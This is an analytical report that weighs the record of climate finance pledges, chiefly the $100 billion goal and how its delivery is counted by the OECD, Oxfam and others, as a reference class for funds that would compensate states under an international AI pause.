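# The track record of large climate finance pledges as a benchmark for AI pause funds

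## What was promised on climate, and what an AI pause fund would be

Climate finance is money that developed countries provide or mobilise for climate action in developing countries. Rich governments have pledged round-number totals since 2009. Some proposals for AI raise the question of whether rich states would pay if a global pause in AI development depended on their compensating other states. The record of climate finance pledges is the closest large body of evidence on that question.

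### What an AI pause is, and who might want paying

An AI pause is an international agreement to temporarily stop or cap the training of frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models. Training is the stage at which a developer runs thousands of specialised chips to build a new model. Under most proposals, people could keep using existing models.

Proposed AI pauses differ mainly in how long they would last and what would trigger them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a halt led by the United States and China that could last decades. Under Plan A, from the AI Futures Project research group, the two countries would sign an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040, according to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The Existential Risk Observatory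 prefers a pause that begins only when AI safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable.

A pause of any design needs wide membership because, as the campaign group PauseAI concedes, countries will not risk their competitive advantage by stopping while others carry on. So the agreement has to include states that expect to lose by it, and some of those might ask for money.

The largest claim would probably be for forgone growth. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that signatories would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial and lasting rise in growth rates. If a country with a $1 trillion economy gave up one percentage point of growth a year for five years, its economy would end up about $50 billion a year smaller than otherwise, and it would lose roughly $150 billion of output over the period. The one point is only an illustration, but it suggests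 how quickly such claims could exceed any sum that donors have promised on climate.

Idle computing capacity is easier to price. A state or company that bought chips for training could no longer use them for that, though it could use some to run existing models. Countries with no frontier developer and few data centres could claim for lost access, because they would go without the better models they had expected to buy from abroad.

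A pause fund, as used here, is a hypothetical fund that compensates states for what they lose under an AI pause. None exists. Aaron Scher and colleagues expect security and access to AI infrastructure to persuade reluctant states to join, with sanctions where those fail. Offering access has a precedent. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher describes civil nuclear power as a sort of compensation, under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, for states that gave up nuclear weapons. Those states gave up a weapon and got electricity, whereas states in a pause would give up the next generation of AI and get the current one. That trade is less attractive, which is one reason to think some states would hold out for cash.

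### The climate convention and its two groups of countries

International climate talks take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Its members meet nearly every year at a numbered conference of the parties, or COP. COP15 was held in Copenhagen in 2009 and COP29 in Baku in 2024.

The convention obliges developed countries to help developing ones pay for climate action. For this purpose, the developed countries are the 23 listed in Annex II, plus the European Union (Gabbatiss, 2025, *Seven charts showing how the $100bn climate-finance goal was met*). The list includes the United States, Japan and much of Europe. China and the United Arab Emirates are not on it, and both still receive climate finance; China got more than $3 billion over 2021 and 2022. Other countries may contribute voluntarily.

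A pause fund would start without a list of which countries must pay. Of the two states that matter most to a pause, the UN climate convention's list names the United States but not China.

### Where the $100 billion came from

The convention created a duty to pay but set no collective sum. *Rebuilding Confidence and Trust After the $100 billion* (Skounti and Erzini Vernoit, 2024) traces the first such sum to June 2009, when the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, proposed $100 billion a year by 2020 to help win a deal at Copenhagen. Brown called it a "working figure" and wanted to get the talks past a stand-off over hypothetical numbers, according to Dialogue Earth's *UK proposes $100-billion climate fund*. The Group of 77 and China, the bloc in which developing countries negotiate, had suggested 1% of rich countries' GDP, or about $400 billion a year counted as grants, which one British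 official called an "obviously fantasy figure".

Brown's offer came with proposals for how to raise and count the money. *The Road to Copenhagen* (2009), a white paper from Britain's Department of Energy and Climate Change, said that the government wanted a share of climate money to come on top of aid, and that it would spend no more than 10% of its own aid on projects serving both development and climate goals. The government wanted each country's contribution to depend on its emissions and ability to pay. It also wanted some automatic source of revenue, and described a Norwegian plan to auction 2% of national emission permits, which Norway thought would raise $15–30 billion a year.

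The United States adopted the $100 billion figure on 17 December 2009, near the end of the Copenhagen conference, but did not specify a mechanism for delivering the money. In *Remarks at the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, Clinton (2009), then secretary of state, offered to work with others towards $100 billion a year by 2020, on the condition that all major economies cut emissions and let others check whether they were doing so. Clinton made clear that this meant China. When a reporter asked where the money would come from, Clinton declined to discuss "how we would fund money that we haven't yet agreed to fund".

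In paragraph 8 of the UNFCCC's *The Copenhagen Accord* (2009), developed countries "commit to a goal of mobilizing jointly" $100 billion a year by 2020, "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation". The money is to come from "a wide variety of sources, public and private, bilateral and multilateral".

The $100 billion pledge is loosely worded. It commits countries to a goal rather than a payment. "Mobilising" is looser than "providing" because private investment can count if public money drew it in. "Jointly" gives no country a share, so nobody can show that a particular country fell short of its own. The phrase "new and additional", which mattered a great deal to developing countries, appears in the same paragraph's general opening and alongside a smaller promise of about $30 billion for 2010–2012, but not in the sentence with the $100 billion.

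Several developing countries objected to the accord, and the conference decided only to "take note" of it, according to IISD (2009), a research institute that covers the talks. *Rebooting a failed promise of climate finance* (2021) calls it impossible to know whether donors delivered, because the pledge was not specific about which funding could count. That is true of the pledge as written but too strong as a general claim, since anyone who first states a way of counting can still get an answer.

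The $100 billion figure seems best described as "more or less a compromise", as Joe Thwaites puts it in NRDC's *To Speed Up Climate Progress, Support for Developing Countries Is Key*. It was at the low end of the estimates of need, and governments could agree on it. In the British white paper, the department wrote that recent estimates put the need at around $100 billion a year by 2020, but it expected private investors to be the main source. Other figures were much higher. Nicholas Stern, the economist who had led the British government's review of climate economics, wrote in 2009 that rich countries should be giving about $200 billion a year by the early 2020s, on top of existing aid commitments. Half would go to adaptation (coping with a changed climate) and half to mitigation (cutting emissions). Skounti and Erzini Vernoit take Stern to have meant public money only. Yet Stern also worked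 with Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, on a proposal for Copenhagen that asked for $100 billion by 2020, according to LSE.

### The promises since

The later promises, as Skounti and Erzini Vernoit and the tracking project Climate Funds Update set them out, are these:

- 2010, Cancún (COP16): the conference formally recognises the $100 billion goal.
- 2015, Paris (COP21): developed countries "intend" to continue the goal through 2025, and the parties agree to set a new one before then, from a floor of $100 billion a year.
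- 2021, Glasgow (COP26): developed countries promise to at least double their adaptation finance from 2019 levels by 2025.
- 2022, Sharm el-Sheikh (COP27): the parties agree to create the loss and damage fund, for developing countries that climate change has already harmed. They approve its rules a year later in Dubai (COP28).
- 2024, Baku (COP29): the parties set a target of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", and call on "all actors" to raise the flow from all sources to $1.3 trillion.
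- 2025, Belém (COP30): the parties call for "efforts to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035", without a clear baseline.

The sums grow over time, and the verbs mostly get weaker.

### Ways of counting

Money promised to a fund is pledged, signed, paid in and then disbursed, and the amount can shrink at each stage. For example, a government might pledge $100 million at a COP but, after its parliament objects, sign a contribution agreement for only $80 million. A year later, the fund might have received $50 million (paid in) and sent $10 million to a country rebuilding after a cyclone (disbursed). A news story about a "$100 million fund" and a complaint that only $10 million has arrived can therefore both accurately describe the same contribution.

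Most international climate finance has taken the form of loans, which raise a different problem. Counting a $100 million loan at face value treats it as if the borrower will repay none of it. The grant equivalent counts only the part that the lender in effect gives away, which is the amount lent minus the present value of the repayments. If the future repayments are worth $70 million today, the grant equivalent is $30 million. This would be the measure that matters for a pause fund, because a state that has lost $100 million and receives a $100 million loan on market terms has received no compensation.

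Donors can also count mobilised private finance, which is private investment that public money is judged to have drawn in. If a development bank lends $20 million to a solar plant, and a private investor who would otherwise not have invested adds $60 million, donors can report $80 million.

Additionality concerns whether climate money comes on top of existing aid or out of it. A government with a $10 billion aid budget could take $1 billion meant for schools and spend it on sea walls, or relabel $1 billion of projects it was already funding. Either way, it reports $1 billion of climate finance, but developing countries receive no more money in total. If it instead raises the budget to $11 billion to fund the sea walls, the $1 billion is additional.

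Real cases are harder to judge, because nobody knows for certain what a government would have spent otherwise and the parties have never agreed on a baseline. One strict test counts only money above the long-standing aid target of 0.7% of national income. Skounti and Erzini Vernoit report that only Norway passed when the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, applied this test to the 2010–2012 climate finance.

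### Estimating from a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. To predict when a new railway will open, someone can study its construction schedule, or they can look up how late the last fifty railways were and start from there, adjusting for anything unusual about this one. The second method discards detail, but it helps guard against the scheduler's optimism.

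Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Climate finance arguably belongs in the class for a pause fund, because rich states promised a large round sum for a shared global problem, partly to get others to sign an agreement. However, *Agreements Have a Clock* starts from the objection that a government that restrains its AI industry may lose technological leadership to a foreign programme. Money may not make up for that kind of loss. The climate promises are also not independent, since mostly the same donors made them in the same forum. Six or seven such pledges therefore provide less evidence than six or seven unrelated cases would, and are closer to one case observed for a long time.

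Two ratios make it possible to use the climate record as a benchmark. The promise-to-need ratio is the sum promised divided by an estimate of the sum needed. For the $100 billion goal, this ratio varies by a factor of four depending on the estimate. It is 1 on the white paper's estimate, 0.5 on Stern's, and 0.25 on the highest estimate that NRDC mentions, $400 billion a year.

The delivery ratio is the sum delivered divided by the sum promised, reported with the counting method used. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which tracks the goal at the donors' request, counted $83.3 billion for 2020, the deadline year. That gives a delivery ratio of 0.83, with loans counted at face value and mobilised private finance included.

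Multiplying the two ratios gives the share of the need that the money covered. That share is about 0.42 (0.5 × 0.83) on Stern's estimate of the need and about 0.21 on the $400 billion estimate. If Stern meant only public money, the 0.42 is too high, because the $83.3 billion includes private investment.

Neither ratio measures how late the money arrived. By the OECD's count, the total first passed $100 billion in 2022, two years after the deadline and thirteen years after the promise. Under Plan A the pause lasts five years, so compensation due at the start but paid two years late would arrive with 40% of the pause over.

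## Donors' own accounts of the $100 billion goal

By the OECD's count, donors missed the $100 billion goal in 2020 and 2021 but exceeded it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The goal also covered 2025, but the OECD does not expect to have data for that year before 2027. The count is close to a self-assessment because it relies on what donor governments, development banks and climate funds report about their own activities, although the OECD applies the same rules to all their figures.

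The table gives the totals in billions of dollars. The totals for the first three years come from the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2022* (2024), and those for the last two from Argus Media's *Rich nations beat $100bn climate finance goal in 2023-4* (2026), which reports the OECD's latest update. The delivery ratio is the total divided by $100 billion.

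| Year | Bilateral public | Multilateral public | Export credits | Mobilised private | Total | Delivery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 31.4 | 36.9 | 1.9 | 13.1 | 83.3 | 0.83 |
| 2021 | 34.5 | 38.7 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 89.6 | 0.90 |
| 2022 | 41.0 | 50.6 | 2.4 | 21.9 | 115.9 | 1.16 |
| 2023 | 50.2 | 54.1 | 5.6 | 22.9 | 132.8 | 1.33 |
| 2024 | 43.9 | 57.7 | 4.6 | 30.5 | 136.7 | 1.37 |

Donors reported $558 billion over the five years, against the $500 billion they had promised, and had made up the early shortfall by the end of 2023. According to the OECD, its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said when the 2022 figure came out that that year's surplus "goes some way towards making up for the two year delay". That is fair if only the total matters, but donors had promised a yearly amount from a fixed date, and a surplus in 2023 is worth less to a country that needed the money in 2020.

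### How the OECD builds a total

Bilateral public finance is money that a donor government gives or lends directly, through its aid agency or its own development bank. Donors report it to the UN climate convention, but under the current rules the reports arrive three to four years after the year they cover. To publish *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024* sooner, the OECD asked donors for their 2023 and 2024 figures in advance. It estimated one donor's figures from that donor's general aid data.

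This lag would be a serious problem for a pause fund. If a pause lasted five years and donors reported on the same schedule, the official accounts for the pause's first year would not appear until it was nearly over.

Multilateral public finance comes from institutions with many member countries, mostly development banks such as the World Bank. Developing countries own part of these banks, so the OECD counts only the share of each bank's climate finance that it attributes to developed countries. It calculates that share from members' past and recent contributions and, where relevant, the bank's capacity to raise money on capital markets. The share is 100% for the European Investment Bank, 61.2% for the African Development Bank and 28.6% for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. A $100 million climate loan from the African Development Bank therefore adds $61.2 million to the total. In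 2024, development banks provided $71.3 billion of climate finance, of which the OECD counted $50.5 billion.

Export credits are loans, guarantees and insurance that a government agency offers to help foreign customers buy from its country's exporters. Those counted toward the goal mostly support renewable energy. Eurodad, a European network of campaign groups that works on debt, objects to including them, arguing in *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* that they mainly benefit companies in developed countries. But the credits are too small to affect whether donors met the goal in any of the five years.

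The last component is mobilised private finance, which the OECD measures deal by deal. A public body might mobilise this money by guaranteeing a loan, for instance, or by buying shares in the company. Where several public bodies back the same project, each reports only its own portion, so the OECD does not count the same private dollar twice. The OECD excludes investment that followed from a change in policy and investment made without public involvement. From 2023, it widened the measure slightly to include money mobilised through some kinds of technical assistance, so a little of the recent growth may come from the new rule.

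The OECD's list of developed countries is somewhat longer than the convention's list of countries obliged to pay, because it includes every EU member state, Liechtenstein and Monaco. China is not on the OECD's list, so its direct lending for climate projects abroad does not count towards the goal.

### Why the total jumped in 2022

The total rose by $26.3 billion, or about 30%, in 2022, which took donors past the goal. Development banks supplied nearly half of the increase, as their counted finance rose from $34.3 billion to $46.9 billion. Mobilised private finance rose by $7.5 billion and bilateral finance by $6.5 billion, while money from the multilateral climate funds fell by $0.8 billion. Among individual donors, the United States made by far the largest difference. Gabbatiss found that its bilateral climate finance more than tripled between 2021 and 2022, under President Biden.

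A development bank can report more climate finance by lending more, or by devoting a larger share of its lending to projects it classes as climate-related. The Government of Canada's *Climate finance delivery plan progress report* states that the World Bank Group delivered a record $31.7 billion in climate finance in its 2022 financial year, 36% of its total financing. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026) reports that the share had reached 48% by 2025. Some of the growth since 2022 therefore probably reflects a change in what the bank lends for, or in how it labels its loans.

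The rise in private finance is harder to explain. The OECD says it cannot single out causes at this level, but thinks that public finance contributed by growing and by becoming somewhat more effective at attracting private investors. It also notes that private finance mobilised for development of all kinds grew by 27% in the same year. Private finance for climate projects grew faster, by 52%, but this seems to have been part of a wider increase.

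The OECD had not expected donors to meet the goal so soon. The OECD's *Forward‑looking Scenarios of Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries* explains that Canada and Germany asked it to project the total up to 2025 ahead of COP26 in 2021. The projections combined donors' stated spending commitments with the development banks' own forecasts, and added assumptions about private finance and export credits. The OECD (2021) concluded that donors would probably meet the goal in 2023. The total for 2021 was slightly above $88 billion, the top of the projected range, and the total for 2022 reached a level that the OECD had thought possible only by 2025.

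A projection based on donors' spending plans was too low, while the 2009 promise, made without such plans, was too high. This is a reason to give more weight to a pause fund's yearly spending plans than to its headline sum. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from a single episode, and banks and private investors produced most of the increase in 2022.

### What the 2024 total consisted of

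Public finance fell by 2.6% in 2024, to $101.6 billion, while mobilised private finance rose by 33%, to $30.5 billion. (NRDC's figure for public finance is $106.2 billion because it includes export credits.) The fall was entirely in bilateral finance, which dropped by $6.3 billion, or 12%.

There are two explanations for the drop, and both could be right. Raphael Jachnik, who led the OECD's report, said that it partly reflected a return to more normal levels after a sharp rise in 2023, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026). NRDC suggests that cuts to aid may have begun to affect climate finance. It calls the decline in public finance the first ever, although the OECD's series has a small dip in 2015. Bilateral finance was still higher in 2024 than in 2022, which favours Jachnik's explanation. The 8.5% fall in total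 aid in 2024 favours NRDC's.

The OECD says development banks drove most of the growth in private finance. But according to Down To Earth's account of the report, the amount the banks mobilised rose from $14.3 billion to $17.4 billion. That is only about 40% of the total increase in private finance.

Loans made up $68.5 billion (67%) of the public money and grants $29.7 billion (29%). The remainder was mainly equity investment. Grants have grown from $25.6 billion in 2022, but they were only 22% of the 2024 total, which includes private finance and export credits.

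About three-quarters of bilateral loans are concessional, meaning their terms are better than the market offers. According to Eurodad, only around a quarter of multilateral loans are concessional, although the OECD warns that bilateral and multilateral lenders define the term differently.

A loan can also count as "concessional" with a fairly small subsidy. For a bilateral loan to the government of an upper-middle-income country, the grant equivalent has to be at least 10% of the amount lent. A $100 million loan to Brazil's government could therefore qualify if the lender in effect gave away $10 million, and the OECD would add the full $100 million to its total. The threshold is 15% for lower-middle-income countries and 45% for low-income ones.

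Of the 2024 total, $86.9 billion went to mitigation, $34.7 billion to adaptation and $15.1 billion to projects that served both. Adaptation's share was about a quarter, down from a peak of a third in 2020. According to the OECD's figures, donors needed to add $5.8 billion in 2025 to keep their Glasgow promise on adaptation.

Low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, about 7% of the total, down from $11.1 billion in 2022. Lower-middle-income countries received 39%. Low-income countries received only 3% of the private finance that donors mobilised between 2016 and 2024. Investors and most lenders want projects that can pay them back. India was by far the largest recipient in 2021 and 2022, with $14.1 billion. Nearly all of it was loans, and almost half went to urban metro and rail lines. A state with a claim on a pause fund would have lost income, but it might not have a railway or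 solar plant to finance.

Donors very probably exceeded $100 billion again in 2025, although *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) found that new public pledges have since fallen sharply. The development banks' own reports put their climate finance for low- and middle-income countries at a record $103 billion in 2025, up 21%. If the part the OECD counts grew at the same rate, it would have reached about $61 billion. The total would then have passed $100 billion even if everything else in it had fallen by half from its 2024 level.

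### How far the figures can be trusted

The OECD's series is good evidence of whether climate finance is rising and what it consists of. Its rules have stayed broadly the same since 2016, so a generous rule, such as counting loans at face value, inflates every year's total and leaves most of the upward trend intact. Donors have some freedom in what they label as climate finance because the convention has no clear rules about it. Japan, for example, included an $18 million loan to a liquefied natural gas company in Senegal. But such fossil fuel projects made up less than 1% of the power-sector funding that Gabbatiss identified in sub-Saharan Africa.

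The two-year delay depends more on the method, because it is based on the year the total first reached $100 billion. Public finance alone was $91.6 billion in 2022 and first passed $100 billion in 2023, which would make donors three years late. The Copenhagen Accord allowed private money to count, so two years is correct for the promise as worded. The three-year figure is probably the better guide for a pause fund, because private investors have no obvious reason to help compensate a government for lost growth. Grants would be the closest match to compensation, and they have never reached a third of the $100 billion.

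The series does not measure what the money cost donors. Development banks use their members' contributions to borrow on capital markets, and lend much more than those members paid in. The $12.6 billion rise in the banks' counted finance in 2022 therefore did not require donor governments to budget an extra $12.6 billion that year. The OECD also does not publish each donor's share of the multilateral money, so Gabbatiss estimated the shares from each country's stake in the banks and its payments into the funds. Oxfam, which discounts much of the value of loans, puts the true value of climate finance in 2022 at $28–35 billion.

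The accounts also don't show whether the money was new. The OECD records what donors spent on climate projects but doesn't estimate what they would otherwise have spent on aid. The Center for Global Development's *$100 Billion of Climate Finance Provided* estimates that at least a third came out of existing development budgets. If a pause fund's accounts were kept the same way, donors could take a state's compensation out of its existing aid and the pledge would still be recorded as met.

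## Independent recounts of the same money

Published totals for climate finance in 2022 range from $28 billion to $116 billion. They draw on overlapping records from the same governments and development banks but differ in what they include. Countries have never agreed on an accounting method for the $100 billion goal, according to the UNFCCC Standing Committee on Finance's *Second report on progress towards achieving the goal* (2024).

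The table compares five totals for that year. The committee gives the OECD's figure, Oxfam's estimate and the sum of what donors reported. *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025*, by the charities Oxfam and CARE, adds a total for public money alone. The Center for Global Development's *Baselines for the New Climate Goal* adds a total in grant equivalents.

| Total | $ billion, 2022 | What it includes |
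|---|---|---|
| OECD | 115.9 | Public loans and grants at face value, export credits, mobilised private finance |
| Oxfam and CARE | 95.3 | Public money only, at face value |
| Donors' own reports (preliminary) | 67.1 | Mostly bilateral money and payments into development banks and funds, but not what those institutions then lent |
| Center for Global Development | 38 | Grant equivalents, including payments into banks and funds |
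| Oxfam | 28–35 | Grant equivalents, with stricter discounts for climate relevance and loan terms |

When everyone counts public money at face value, the totals nearly agree. Oxfam and CARE's total of $95.3 billion is within about 4% of the OECD's $91.6 billion for public finance. The Center for Global Development's *Has the $100 Billion Climate Goal Been Reached?*, published shortly before the OECD's results for 2022, estimated about $90 billion. Growth in climate finance between 2020 and 2022 was also similar under either method, at 39% on the OECD's count and 32–41% on Oxfam's.

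### How Oxfam reaches its estimate

*Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026) explains Oxfam's latest method for measuring donors' financial effort, which Oxfam treats as the money they in effect give away for climate purposes.

They start from the OECD's database of climate-related projects because governments' reports to the UN lack some of the information they need. They drop any project whose provider is not a developed country. For development banks, they keep only the share that the OECD attributes to developed countries. Up to this point, they follow the OECD closely.

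They then discount bilateral projects according to their climate relevance. Donors use a scale called the Rio markers to score each project separately for adaptation and mitigation, giving 2 for a main aim, 1 for a secondary aim and 0 for neither. A new road with larger storm drains might score 1 for adaptation. Kowalzig and colleagues count 30% to 50% of the money if climate is a secondary aim, and 85% to 100% if it is the main one. The lower percentages are the strictest that any donor uses in its own reports (Canada and New Zealand use 30%, Switzerland 85%). The high estimate uses 50% and 100%, or the donor's own percentage where that is lower.

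There are two exceptions. A project that scores 1 for both adaptation and mitigation counts for anything from 30% to 100%. Development bank money gets no discount, because the banks report the climate part of each project instead of using the markers. Kowalzig and colleagues accept that this may give the banks too much credit.

When climate is a secondary aim of a project, donors count anywhere from 30% to 100% of the funding as climate finance. Kowalzig and colleagues infer from this range that some donors count too much. They concede that others could instead be counting too little, but think this unlikely because governments are under pressure to report large sums. That seems right, though the argument is based on donors' incentives rather than a review of the projects.

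The last step replaces the face value of loans with their grant equivalents. Grants count in full, while equity, export credits, guarantees and mobilised private finance count as zero. Zero is harsh for equity, since a government that buys shares in a risky solar company may well lose money. But instruments other than loans and grants made up only about $3 billion of public climate finance in 2024, so a fairer value for equity would barely change the total.

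Suppose a donor lends $10 million on concessional terms for an irrigation project with adaptation as a secondary aim. If the donor reports half the value of such projects, it would record $5 million of climate finance. Oxfam would first reduce the $10 million to between $3 million and $5 million, then count only the grant equivalent of that amount. In 2024, the average concessional bilateral loan had a grant equivalent of 34% of its face value, so the project would count for $1.0–1.7 million.

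Applying the method to everything in the database gives $31–42.5 billion for 2023 and $32.5–44.5 billion for 2024. The 2024 delivery ratio against the $100 billion promise is therefore about 0.33 to 0.45, compared with 1.37 on the OECD's count. At best, about half of the reported adaptation money remains after the discounts, but only about a fifth of the mitigation money does, probably because donors use more grants for adaptation.

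### Where the other $90–100 billion goes

The two totals for 2024 differ by $92–104 billion. Development banks account for about $40 billion of the difference, because much of their lending costs them little or nothing. Another $35 billion is private finance and export credits, which Oxfam values at zero. Bilateral finance accounts for $16–25 billion, and climate funds and other multilateral bodies make up the rest.

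Kowalzig and colleagues accept that the official figures may follow the way donors agreed to measure progress, and argue only that the figures overstate donors' effort. Oxfam's publicity is less careful. *Rich countries exaggerating "true value" of climate finance by about $100 billion* accuses donors of having "inflated" the value of what they provide, and puts the overstatement at about $100 billion in 2024, compared with $88 billion in 2022.

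The $88 billion gap is based on the low end of Oxfam's range for 2022. The low end for 2024 would give a gap of $104 billion, while the high ends would give $81 billion for 2022 and $92 billion for 2024. So the gap widened by $11–16 billion. But private finance and export credits, which automatically widen the gap when they grow, rose by about $11 billion over the same two years. Most of the extra "exaggeration" is therefore investment that the Copenhagen Accord allowed donors to count.

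The Center for Global Development's estimate of $38 billion for 2022 is a useful check on Oxfam's. Its bilateral figure of $21 billion falls within Oxfam's range of $16.5–23.4 billion, but its multilateral figure of $16 billion is higher than Oxfam's, which is about $11.5 billion. For multilateral finance, the Center multiplies what donors paid into banks and funds by the climate share of those institutions' spending, whereas Oxfam estimates how much the institutions gave away in their own loans and grants. Both estimates rely on the Rio markers, so widespread over-tagging would affect both. Still, two groups working separately concluded that donors' effort was around a third of the headline total or less.

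### What a loan is worth

Much of the dispute is about how to value a loan. For example, a borrower might pay 2% annual interest on a $100 million loan and repay the principal in one sum after 10 years. The lender would receive $2 million a year for 10 years and $100 million at the end.

The discount rate measures how much less a future payment is worth today. At a rate of 5%, the ten interest payments are worth $15.4 million today and the final repayment $61.4 million, for a total of $76.8 million. The grant equivalent is therefore about $23 million.

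For a loan of this type, the calculation reduces to

grant equivalent = L × (r − c) × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] ÷ r

where L is the amount lent, c the interest rate, r the discount rate and n the number of years. If the discount rate equals the interest rate, the grant equivalent is zero. If it is lower, the grant equivalent is negative and the lender makes a profit.

| Discount rate | Value today of repayments ($ million) | Grant equivalent ($ million) |
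|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 3% | 91.5 | 8.5 |
| 5% | 76.8 | 23.2 |
| 6% | 70.6 | 29.4 |
| 7% | 64.9 | 35.1 |
| 9% | 55.1 | 44.9 |

The OECD's standard method for aid loans uses a fixed discount rate for each group of borrowers: 6% for upper-middle-income countries, 7% for lower-middle-income countries and 9% for the poorest. The same loan would therefore have a grant equivalent of $29 million if it went to Brazil and $45 million if it went to a low-income country.

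Oxfam's method uses the donor's own borrowing rate, plus up to three percentage points for the risk that the recipient will not repay. For a government that borrows at 3% and lends to a country in the riskiest class, the rate would be 6%. If that country were also poor, Oxfam would record $29 million where the OECD's method gives $45 million.

The choice of rates matters a lot for some lenders. Using Oxfam's rates, Kowalzig and colleagues put the average grant equivalent of Japan's concessional loans in 2024 at 42% of face value, compared with 70% using the OECD's. For the World Bank's main lending arm, the figures are −4.6% and 6.9%. The negative figure means that, on Oxfam's rates, the bank could expect a small profit from those loans even after allowing for defaults.

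The choice of discount rate affects the total less than it used to. Replacing Oxfam's rates with the OECD's would raise the 2024 estimate by about $4 billion, to $36.6–49.3 billion. The same change would have added $9–10.5 billion in 2023. Kowalzig and colleagues say that market interest rates have risen towards the OECD's fixed rates.

That rise also makes Oxfam's estimates harder to compare over time. Until recently, Oxfam assumed that bilateral loans on non-concessional terms had no grant equivalent. Now that donors pay more to borrow, it puts the grant equivalent of these loans at 11% of face value on average for 2024. Some of the increase since 2022 may therefore reflect donors' higher borrowing costs rather than greater generosity. Kowalzig and colleagues have also changed how they value bank loans, and they warn against reading the figures as a strict time series. If a pause fund promised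 a sum in grant equivalents, the agreement would need to fix the discount rate or a rule for setting it, because otherwise the recorded compensation could rise whenever interest rates did.

### Cost to the donor and value to the recipient

A loan on good terms can be worth more to the recipient than it costs the donor. Suppose the borrower in the example would pay 9% on the open market, while the appropriate discount rate for the donor is 5%. The loan costs the donor $23 million in present value but is worth $45 million to the borrower. Even a loan that earns a development bank a small profit can help a government that would otherwise borrow at a much higher rate.

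This is the best reply to Oxfam's low valuation of bank loans. Oxfam set out to measure effort, so its figure is not wrong, but it understates what recipients gain, which would matter more to them when deciding whether to accept a deal.

A pause fund could make some use of the difference by lending cheaply to states with high borrowing costs. But states with large AI industries often borrow on good terms already, so a cheap loan would be worth little more to them than it cost the donors.

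### Whether the money was new

Oxfam's estimate leaves additionality aside, so a grant counts in full even if the donor took the money from existing aid.

The Center for Global Development found that at least a third of climate finance in 2022 came from existing budgets. It compared climate finance with the growth in developed countries' total development finance, which rose by about $67 billion from 2009 to 2022, from $175.6 billion to $242.7 billion. It estimated climate finance in 2022 at $106.8 billion, so about $40 billion of that, or 37%, must have come from money that donors were already providing. In constant prices, the share is 34%.

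The calculation is broadly sound, but the true share could be lower than "at least a third". The $106.8 billion includes $14.4 billion of private finance, which did not come from aid budgets. *Rich countries met $100bn climate-finance goal by 'relabelling existing aid'* (Gabbatiss, 2024) reports the same calculation for public finance and export credits alone, which gives $27 billion out of $94.2 billion, or 29%. The share could be lower still, because the Center for Global Development counted donors' payments into development banks but did not account for the banks lending more from each dollar paid in.

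Leaving out aid to Ukraine, however, raises the share of public climate finance that came from existing budgets to nearly half. The growth in development finance includes $18.8 billion for Ukraine in 2022, only about 2% of which had a climate aim. Without it, development finance would have grown by roughly $48 billion. So a third is a reasonable middle estimate. Donors also paid for some climate projects before 2009, though nobody measured how many, so part of this "existing" money may always have been for climate.

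The evidence of relabelling is clearest for 2022, the year donors first met the goal. The Center for Global Development estimated that bilateral climate finance rose by $9.7 billion that year. Bilateral development finance as a whole, excluding the cost of housing refugees, rose by $10.3 billion, but support for Ukraine more than accounted for that increase, rising from $1.8 billion to $18.8 billion. Bilateral finance for all other recipients fell by $7.3 billion, to $135.4 billion, while climate's share of it rose from 17% to 25%. By value, donors turned about one in 13 existing projects towards climate that year.

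These totals don't show whether a donor, for example, cancelled a clinic and built a wind farm or added a paragraph about flooding to the plans for a bridge. Ian Mitchell, who led the analysis, told Gabbatiss that the first takes money from other development work and the second provides no climate finance.

Joe Thwaites of NRDC replied that whether a shift is bad depends on where the money comes from. The think tank ODI had found that much of the reclassified money came from energy and transport, where a donor might have funded a solar plant instead of a gas one. This is a fair defence of some climate projects, which can also serve development.

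How much of the climate money was additional also depends heavily on the baseline. Development finance has grown in dollars since 2009 but slipped from 0.45% to 0.44% of donors' national income, so none of the climate money was additional when measured by share of income. The Center for Global Development's *How Much Climate ODA Is New and Additional?* makes the same comparison for official aid alone, using data for 2021. Aid of the kinds that could pay for climate projects had grown by $40 billion since 2009, after inflation, but stayed at about 0.25% of national income. Donors' climate aid came to at least $46 billion, so at most about 90% of it was additional to the 2009 dollar level, and none was additional to the 2009 share of income.

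Earlier studies also show that the additional share depends on the baseline. CARE's *Research* put the share for 2018 at 46% when measured against the aid donors gave in 2009, and at 6% when measured against the old target of 0.7% of national income. Mitchell, Ritchie and Tahmasebi (2021) found in *Is Climate Finance Towards $100 Billion "New and Additional"?* that almost half of the OECD's total was not new. They noted that France and Japan had reported large increases in bilateral climate aid without materially raising their overall aid.

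All of these baselines assume that aid would otherwise have stayed level, in dollars or as a share of income. The figures understate how much of the climate money was new if donors would have cut aid without the climate goal, and overstate it if growing economies would have led them to raise aid anyway.

### India's objections in 2015

India's finance ministry had made most of these arguments by November 2015, just before the Paris conference. The OECD had recently reported climate finance of $52 billion for 2013 and $62 billion for 2014, and its secretary-general had said that donors were more than halfway to the goal. The ministry's *Climate Change Finance, Analysis of a Recent OECD Report* objects that the OECD counted commitments instead of money that had crossed borders, made no attempt to identify new money, counted loans at face value, and relied on reports from agencies that had reasons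 to exaggerate.

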